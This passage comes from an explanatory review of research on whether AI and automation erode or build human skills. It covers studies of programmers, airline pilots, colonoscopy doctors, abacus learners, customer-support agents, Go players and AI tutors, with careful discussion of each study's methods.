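| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
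| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33 per cent, and the twelve in the bottom three about 69 per cent, roughly what people scored without AI. The programmers who only asked about concepts were also nearly as fast as those who had the assistant write everything. On these figures, a programmer could use AI and learn as much as one working without it.

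But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who asks how Trio works may be more curious than one who pastes in the instructions, and may have learned more anyway. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the recordings don't show a causal link. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classifies this experiment as one that randomises access to AI but only observes how people use it. The Turkish trial is more informative on this point because it randomly assigned some pupils a chatbot that withheld answers.

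Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. Liu's team also recruited online and asked people not to use AI on the final problems. If some ignored the request, the results could be off in either direction.

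### The price of a hint

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues tried to influence how much people relied on help by charging for it. They had 124 American graduates solve logic puzzles, each with five clues that fixed the order of six objects. People worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again for about eight minutes.

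During the 20 minutes, one group had no help. The other two could press a button that revealed where one of the objects belonged. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money. Each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" was a simple simulation that was always right, so the results could not be affected by AI errors.

The researchers scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. Between the opening and closing tests, people with no help improved by 1.95 objects a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. Like Dev, the new driver with a navigator, the people with cheap help learned a good deal, but apparently less than they would have alone.

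In the closing test the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who had received no help and 87 for those who had received expensive help. The difference between cheap help and no help passes only a lenient statistical test, so the evidence that cheap help slowed people is tentative.

Wu and colleagues also measured how long each person worked on a puzzle before asking for help. For each additional minute, out of 20, that people spent working alone, they were about 1.5 per cent more accurate in the closing test and 2.5 per cent faster. The number of times they asked for help made no difference once the researchers adjusted for starting ability. The idea of displaced practice would predict this, since someone who works for two minutes before taking a hint still gets two minutes of practice. But people chose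 when to ask, so those who held out longest may simply have been better at learning puzzles.

### Brain recordings of people writing essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, attracted more public attention than any of these studies. The researchers had 54 people from universities around Boston write short essays in three sessions over several months. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third had no help. Everyone wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

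The ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how far activity in one part of the brain predicts activity in another. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. In the first session, 15 of the 18 could not quote correctly from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of the 18 in each of the other groups. Kosmyna and colleagues called the result "cognitive debt". News outlets ran headlines about ChatGPT rotting people's brains, though the researchers had expressly asked journalists not to write that.

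Critics of the study by Kosmyna's team have mostly attacked its methods. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) objected to its small sample, its EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting of results and a lack of detail about procedures. They also doubted whether anyone could reproduce the analyses.

Even if every measurement was right, low connectivity during a task would not be atrophy, because EEG records what the brain is doing at the time. Someone reading a paragraph from ChatGPT has less to plan, remember and put into words than someone writing one, so it would be surprising if their brain were as busy. Similarly, a man's pulse is lower on an electric bicycle than on an ordinary one, but a single ride can't show whether his heart has weakened. To find that out, a doctor would have to measure his pulse on the same hill without the motor, before he bought the bicycle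 and again a year later.

Less brain activity can even be a sign of skill, because people often use less of the brain on a task once they have practised it. An EEG recording can show that someone is making less mental effort, but not, on its own, whether she could make the effort if she had to.

The fourth session of the study came closer to testing this. Eighteen people returned, and nine who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided all along. Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers in Australia, offered a simpler explanation in The Conversation in 2025. The unaided group had already done the task three times and had got used to it, whereas the ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. The ChatGPT users had also not written an unaided essay at the start, so the study could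 not show whether their performance had declined.

Forgetting one's own essay is easier to explain. People who save a file remember less of what was in it, and people who let a chatbot write the sentences never had to choose the words. Programming students show the same pattern in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), which compares 29 who had AI with 26 who did not. Straight after the session, 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 85 per cent of the others. When the researchers asked again later, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The students without AI also did better on a wider quiz both times, so here the gap lasted longer than a few minutes.

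Using AI for writing may not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned about the subject.

### From an afternoon to a school career

Few of these trials could have detected atrophy, because few involved a skill that people already had. The Turkish pupils were still learning the mathematics, and the programmers had never seen Trio. The adults doing fractions already had the skill, but ten minutes is far too short to lose it. Studies of experienced doctors who have worked with AI for months, such as the one on endoscopists, are better suited to detecting atrophy.

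For a learner, failing to acquire a skill can matter as much as losing one. Small shortfalls may add up, because later topics depend on earlier ones. A pupil who copies her way through one practice period misses five marks, and she may do the same on the next topic. But she might also catch up in ordinary lessons or when she revises for an exam. A trial that ends the same afternoon cannot show which is more likely.

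The model of displaced practice gives a rough idea of what steady use might do. In the puzzle experiment, people with cheap help improved about two-thirds as much as people with none. If every hour with a tool taught two-thirds as much as an hour without it, long-run skill in the model would settle at 0.77 instead of 0.83. If people learned only a tenth as much, as they might by copying, it would fall to 0.33. The model's numbers are invented, and the two-thirds comes from a difference that may be due to chance, but the calculation suggests why the way people use AI should matter more than whether they use it.

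Some results also suggest that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI while they studied did better on a later test taken without AI, and part of the gain remained a week later. According to Education Week, the Stanford review found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

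The longer-term evidence is observational. *PAUSE* summarises an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges between students and a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could do for them, and they later remembered less of that material in supervised tests. This is nearly a direct observation of AI replacing practice, although much else changed in schools over those ten years.

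*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a competitive programming website that does not enforce any restriction on AI. Among most users, those whose practice records showed more signs of relying on AI improved more slowly. This link did not appear among members of teams for the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics, two elite contests that forbid AI. The researchers think that qualifying for these contests filters out people who let AI replace their practice and selects those who use it to practise better. Both kinds of programmer might submit equally good solutions on the website, and only a contest without AI would show that the first kind had learned much less.

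## Do experts lose skills they already have?

Experts do lose some of the skills that a machine takes over, but the losses are uneven. Airline pilots who rely on cockpit computers still fly fairly well by hand, though less precisely than pilots who do it often. They have more trouble keeping track of where they are and working out what has gone wrong. Accountants forgot routine tasks that software had done for them for over ten years. The best-known evidence about AI is a study of Polish doctors, who found fewer bowel growths without AI after they had started using it than they had before. The study was not a randomised trial, and the doctors may have been looking less carefully rather than losing a skill.

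Experts are a better test of atrophy than beginners because we know they once had the skill. A pupil who has always used a chatbot and can't solve an equation probably never learned how. But a pilot with 18,000 hours in the air once passed an exam in flying without a computer, so if he can't do it now, he has lost the skill. The loss is usually hard to measure because nobody tested how good he was before the computer arrived.

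### The operator who has to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge argued that engineers automate industrial plants partly because they think human operators are unreliable. But they leave the operators to watch the machines and take over when the machines fail, which is the hardest part of the job.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while beginners overshoot and correct themselves repeatedly. Bainbridge warned that "physical skills deteriorate when they are not used", so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also need knowledge to find what has gone wrong, and she thought that faded too, like a school subject someone never thought about again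 after passing the exam.

The operator also has to take over when something has usually gone wrong already, and may have little time to find out what, according to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of Bainbridge's paper. This takes unusual skill from someone who has had unusually little practice. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post on the same paper, adds that Bainbridge assumed people had once done every automated task by hand. Many systems have now been automatic from the start, so their operators never learned the skill.

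The most commonly cited example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. All 228 people on board died. But French investigators reported that the crew had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so the pilots seem to have lacked a skill they were never taught, as well as any they had lost.

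### What airline pilots forget

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the dials and work the controls quite well, but they had forgotten much of the procedure. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone in clear weather, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

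Airline pilots are in a different position, because they fly all the time and could keep their skills up by following what the autopilot does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with various parts of the automation switched off, including the computer that follows the route. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail.

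| Task | Serious errors |
|---|---|
| **Hand-flying without autopilot or guidance, on arrival** | |
| Staying on course | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Holding the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Holding the assigned speed | 7 of 48 attempts |
| **Navigating without the computer** | |
| Setting the final course to the runway | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
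| Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |
| **Dealing with a faulty instrument** | |
| Strayed from altitude by following a bad altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Strayed from heading by following a bad heading indicator | 6 of 16 pilots |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without a serious error. Nearly all could still tune the old radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they went wrong when they had to check the chart, work out where the plane was and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping all this in mind was "flat-out intellectual work". In the instrument tests, all the pilots noticed that the altimeter was behaving oddly, but five never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

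Hand control held up better, though not in every phase of flight. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions. They also missed 4 of 48 on arrival with the autopilot on, so not every error in the table is a sign of lost skill.

Thinking skills may have declined more partly because the pilots practised them less. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, although most of those kept the display showing which way to move the controls. None ever practised navigating without the computer. Still, the 1971 trainees had stopped practising everything and showed the same pattern, so thinking skills are probably also more fragile.

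About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds had wandered from the flight 20 per cent of the time when the navigation computer was running and 5 per cent when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. This is plausible, but with 16 pilots and no earlier tests, it is equally possible that the weaker navigators' minds had always wandered more.

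The study also had no comparison group of pilots who often fly by hand. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues came closer to providing one in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had made 16.6. The airline picked nearly all of them at random and put the test on their work schedules, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. After the autopilot failed, each pilot had to land by hand using basic instruments. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers, even though the captains had more than four times as many flying hours.

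The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier plane, so lack of practice may not explain the whole gap. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly addressed this by testing 126 pilots, including both captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type was the best predictor of precision, and recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or time since flight school.

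The two teams used different standards, which could explain why these results seem to contradict Casner's. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the edge of its scale. Haslbeck's team used the licence limit, which is about half of that, so a pilot could easily exceed it without Casner's team counting an error.

Pilots don't seem to notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* summarises a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for an American airline licence. The Turkish pupils with a chatbot misjudged themselves in much the same way.

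### Accountants without their software

Pilots keep at least some practice, but office software can remove it completely. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, a Finnish information systems researcher, and his colleagues published a study of accountants who had used the same automated system, which had no AI, for more than a decade. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that when the accountants had to work without the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

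The accountants seem to have lost their skills more completely than anyone in the cockpit studies, as the model of displaced practice would predict for people who stop practising altogether. But this was a case study, and nobody had tested them before the software arrived. Some of what looked like forgetting could have been unfamiliarity with rules that had since changed.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

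A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors use it to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during the examination. Because the clinics were in a trial, the AI was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. All 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

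| Period | AI | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result surprised him (Fortune, 2025). The fall did not extend to the most dangerous growths. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six earlier.

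The trial assigned AI by date, but it did not randomise the comparison relevant here, between the months before AI and the months after. Several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between periods of roughly the same length. Busier doctors may look more quickly, and the records did not include how long they looked.

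The patients in the later group were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower after the clinics introduced AI. But the clinics had not recorded why more than a third of the patients needed the examination, so the adjustment may have missed other differences.

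Much of the fall also came from doctors whose rates were high to begin with. One clinic's rate dropped 12 points from 39.7 per cent. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. People with unusually good results in one period tend to do less well in the next, whatever happens in between, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop.

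The last row of the table shows that even with AI, the doctors did no better than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their own detection had got worse and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation, and point out that it would undermine some of the evidence for AI in colonoscopy. If using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, trials that compare days with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. But the same three numbers would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

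### Skill or attention?

The speed of the drop is a reason to doubt that it was atrophy. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in those three months, more than four-fifths as many as before. Even if examinations with AI taught them nothing, so that they lost about half of their practice, an expert's skill in the model would fall by only about 9 per cent in three months. The doctors' detection rate fell by 21 per cent. The model's numbers are invented, but it would be strange for someone with 28 years' experience to lose a fifth of a skill in three months while still using it every week.

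A loss of attention could happen much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was also looking for growths, and another in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they merely expected help from AI. The mammogram experiment is the closest evidence from radiology, and it tested the effect of expectation, which can change in a moment.

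A clinic needs to know whether a doctor missed an adenoma through lack of skill or lack of attention, even though it makes no difference to the patient. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may need only a reminder, while one who has lost the skill needs practice. An experimenter could tell them apart by paying doctors for each adenoma they find without AI, or by warning them that someone will check the recording. If their detection rate recovers immediately, they still have the skill.

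Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation in a letter printed under the study's own title. They think doctors may shift their skill, putting less effort into scanning every frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. That would resemble the translator who gives up some translating to practise editing. But nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

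### Japan and Norway

Two later studies of colonoscopy did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital in Yokohama for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital installed AI kept improving in the rooms without it, and the rest stayed about the same.

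The Japanese study also had weaknesses. Over three years, doctors could have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, the research team included people who had developed the AI. The editorial also describes the Polish drop as largest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were veterans.

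Doctors in the rooms without AI also found nearly twice as many invasive cancers as those in the rooms with it, 31 against 16. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that these cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, large enough for doctors to spot without AI, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had missed.

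In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used a better design for studying atrophy. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after the researchers had removed it. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Three of the six got worse and three got better, as one would expect if their skill had barely changed.

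The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. They scored 36.3 per cent after it was removed, but most of this apparent gain over their starting score disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. So the AI helped them while they were using it, but does not seem to have taught them anything lasting or harmed them.

The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But they never tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so they cannot show that any skill was lost. Their count also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor would be most likely to miss.

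Evidence from other branches of medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In a survey that Lenharo describes, 77 per cent of American physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but the survey did not measure whether they had lost any. The evidence from programming is no better. Shen and Tamkin's trial recruited experienced programmers but tested how well they learned an unfamiliar tool, so it found reduced learning, not a loss of existing skills. An obvious next step would be to test experienced programmers who have handed most of their coding to AI for a year or two, ideally on skills that were measured beforehand.

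### Getting a skill back

Lapsed skills usually come back quickly, so a rusty pilot or accountant may need only a few days of practice. But Bainbridge's operator has no time to practice because the machine has already failed. People in jobs like that have to refresh the skill in advance. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) describes the same problem in armies, with tasks that a soldier may never perform for real.

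Refresher practice works, but it has to be frequent. Gregory Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58 per cent of the monthly group performed CPR excellently, compared with 26 per cent of the three-monthly group and 15 per cent of the yearly group.

Practice also has to exercise the skill people will need. All the pilots in Haslbeck and colleagues' first study had four simulator sessions a year. The captains' latest sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand, which may be another reason the first officers did better. In the 747 study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments during regular training handled the failures no better than those who hadn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines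 rehearse the same few familiar failures, so pilots learn to recognise those and little else.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time on every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She also pointed out that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen. Casner's team advises airline pilots to fly without the guidance display more often, and to practise navigation and fault-finding more often.

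Doctors have proposed something similar. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off and to track doctors' results with and without it separately. Separate tracking would be cheap and would reveal a decline early. Scheduling periods without AI may not be enough, because the Polish doctors already worked without it in nearly half of their examinations, and their detection rate fell in those examinations.

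## When does a tool leave people more able without it?

A tool is most likely to leave people more able if they still do the hard part of the task and the tool shows them how well they did it. Children who learn to use an abacus can get better at arithmetic on paper. Professional Go players have made better moves since they began training with AI, although match rules forbid them to use it. Customer-support agents seem to have learned from an AI assistant, because they still worked faster during outages than they had before using it. Researchers found few losses alongside these gains, but they rarely looked for any.

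### Arithmetic on an imagined abacus

Krakauer's standard example of a complementary tool is the abacus. Skilled users can calculate without it by moving the beads of an imagined one, a technique teachers call mental abacus. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports that experts rival electronic calculators for speed and accuracy. Talking disrupts most people's mental arithmetic, but experts can talk while they calculate, and moving their hands disrupts them much more than talking does. They seem to calculate with images and movements where other people use words, so the abacus has reorganised the task, as Pea would have expected.

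Such experts might have been unusual children to begin with, so Barner and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 204 pupils aged five to seven at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. All the pupils had their usual mathematics lessons plus three extra hours a week for three years. Half spent the extra time on the abacus, first physical and then mental, and half on more of the ordinary curriculum.

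After three years the abacus group was 0.60 standard deviations ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test, 0.24 ahead on a standard calculation test and 0.13 ahead on a standard test of speed. By chance, the children assigned to the abacus had been better at arithmetic from the start. The abacus group still improved more on the arithmetic and calculation tests, but the researchers advise caution about the size of the gain.

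The benefit did not spread beyond arithmetic. By the end, the abacus group was no better at reasoning puzzles, mentally rotating shapes or remembering positions. The training doesn't seem to have harmed their other learning either. Abacus lessons mostly drill procedures, yet these children did at least as well as the others at splitting numbers into hundreds, tens and ones, and their grades in other subjects hardly changed.

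Most of the gain from abacus training went to children who already had a better memory for positions, presumably because they could hold the beads in mind. Some of the same researchers later ran a one-year trial at an American public school, where abacus lessons replaced three of the five weekly mathematics lessons. Only 21 per cent of first-graders could read a multi-digit abacus by the end. The abacus classes did neither better nor worse at arithmetic than the others, despite having fewer than half as many ordinary lessons.

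Wang, Geng and colleagues (2015), at Zhejiang University in China, claim wider benefits in *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities and Modulates Their Relationships*. They randomly assigned 70 seven-year-olds to abacus training or none, and reported an effect on how well the children switched between tasks. But they first tested the children after a year of training, so the groups may have differed before it began, and the gap did not clearly widen after that first test.

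*Dedifferentiation and Transfer in Executive Function and Math Ability*, a five-year study by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), concerns executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control their attention. As children grow, their scores for executive function and mathematics usually become less closely related. The training in the study seemed to reverse this trend, according to Zhejiang University's *Arithmetic skills may “remold” the brain, ZJU scientists find* (2025). A closer link between the two scores does not by itself mean that either has improved.

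### When the assistant breaks down

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers. Agents could use, change or ignore a suggestion, and on average they adopted 38 per cent of them.

Agents solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average with the assistant. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive and the quality of their work slipped a little. These figures measure only how agents performed with the assistant.

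The AI assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, a software engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Agents then had to write every reply themselves, but their chats during outages were still about 15 to 25 per cent shorter than before they had AI. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were barely faster during an outage than before they had it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. If they had been losing skill, they should have got slower.

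An outage has an advantage over most studies of satellite navigation because it takes the tool away from people who rely on it, at a moment they did not choose, while they are doing their jobs. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had easier problems on those days. The researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, so agents may have learned to finish chats sooner without helping anyone more.

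New agents also get faster without AI. Those who never had the assistant went from about 1.8 solved problems an hour to 2.5 in eight to ten months, while those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months. Comparing an agent only with her own past would therefore attribute to the assistant some of what she learned from experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for experience in their main estimates, but an outage of a few hours cannot show how much she would remember six months after losing the assistant. An average across all agents could also hide a loss among the best ones.

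The result may not apply to newer AI systems either. Agents using the 2020 assistant ran the conversation themselves, whereas a current system can handle many chats from start to finish. An agent who only checks its work would get much less practice.

### Go players since AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A free program stronger than any professional became available in 2017, and professionals soon began training with such programs. They cannot use the programs in matches, so decades of match records show how well professionals play unaided.

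In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used an AI program to grade 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to depart from familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game.

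Memorising the program's moves could not explain all of the players' improvement. By the twenty-first move, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, and players' later moves also improved. Players also did better when they chose moves other than the program's first choice, and when they replied to opponents who had done so.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) measured the gain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Before the free program came out, the average professional move left the player with a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5 per cent. Younger players improved most.

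Other things changed in Go over those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement. The best evidence comes from South Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the new programs. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study by Shin and others in which these players did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

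The change in chess was less dramatic. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found fairly steady improvement over four decades, with no jump when neural-network programs arrived in the late 2010s. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. Strong chess programs had already been available for about twenty years when the neural networks appeared, so players probably had less left to learn from the new ones.

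*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the outcome in one part of the board depends on what happens elsewhere. Professionals now keep more connected fights open at once. But the increase began after 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Humans also make more and more errors as these fights build up, while the best programs continue to make few.

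The one clear loss was in variety. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the standard eight-move patterns that players use in the corners at the start of a game. For about 15 years the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of those played. After the free program appeared, their share rose to 37 per cent. This makes professional openings more alike, but it doesn't show that any player has forgotten the older patterns, and most players had good reason to drop them if the program rated them worse. Players also spent less time thinking about these openings and more on later stages, which they cannot prepare in advance. This is more like a translator taking up editing than losing a skill.

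### Tutors that hold back the answer

The AI tutor in the Turkish trial withheld answers, and pupils' exam scores were about the same as they would have been without it. Other AI tutors have done better. In 2025 Google and Eedi, a British company that runs a mathematics learning platform, reported a trial with 165 secondary-school pupils. Some discussed their mistakes by text with a human tutor, and others with an AI model that asked guiding questions while a human tutor checked its messages. The pupils with AI then solved 66 per cent of new problems on the next topic, against 61 per cent for those with a human tutor alone. The trial was small, and the companies ran it themselves.

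Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor that explained one step at a time. Tests right after each lesson showed that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the study compared the tutor with a class, so students working alone from the same careful materials without the AI might have done as well.

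In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that pupils gained about 0.3 standard deviations after six weeks of teacher-led after-school sessions with a chatbot. The comparison pupils had no after-school sessions, so some of the gain could have come from the extra teaching.

The clearest test of when help should arrive comes from chess. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week trial with more than 200 students. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, from the Turkish trial, were among the researchers. Everyone trained on a platform that gave AI tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen half also had a button to get help whenever they wanted.

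Students with the AI button improved by 30 per cent and those without it by 64 per cent. The students with the button played better during training but did much worse when the researchers tested them without AI. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that pressing the button made success less satisfying. They knew they were relying on it too much, yet their requests for help rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last.

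The trial compared two ways of using AI and gave everyone tips, so it cannot show whether the students without the button learned more than they would have from ordinary practice. It does show that adding an option can harm even people who understand the risk and want to improve.

### Healthy users and harmful studies

Benge and Scullin's 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies linked technology use to lower odds of cognitive impairment in middle-aged and older people. In the studies that followed people over several years, technology users' risk of cognitive decline was about 26 per cent lower.

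Following people over time makes it less likely that cognitive decline explains the link, but Alzheimer's disease begins to affect the brain many years before a diagnosis. A 70-year-old who struggles with a new phone may already have the disease, even if she still passes a memory test. People who take up new devices late in life also tend to be wealthier and better educated. The studies' adjustments may not fully account for these differences. The randomised trial of older beginners found no benefit.

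A dementia test is a poor measure of specific skills, because someone could pass it easily and still be unable to drive across town without GPS.

Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, report much gloomier findings from 565 studies of digital technology and 22 more on AI. They say they can't make any claim about net effects because they set out to collect documented harms. About three-quarters of the 565 studies tested people only once, as did all 22 AI studies, although two of the AI studies also had parts that lasted weeks.

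A review that collects only harms can make a harmless technology look dangerous. Suppose researchers ran 4,000 studies of a device that had no effect. By the usual standard of statistical significance, about 100 would find harm by chance, and a review of harms could cite all 100 without mentioning the other 3,900. Many of the effects Žnidarič and colleagues describe are probably real, such as the distraction of a phone that keeps buzzing, but the number of studies is weak evidence of how common harm is.

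Healthier people may have been the ones who chose to use technology in Benge and Scullin's data, while Žnidarič and colleagues chose studies that reported damage for their review. These choices push the results in opposite directions, so the two disagree much less than they seem to.

### What separates gains from losses

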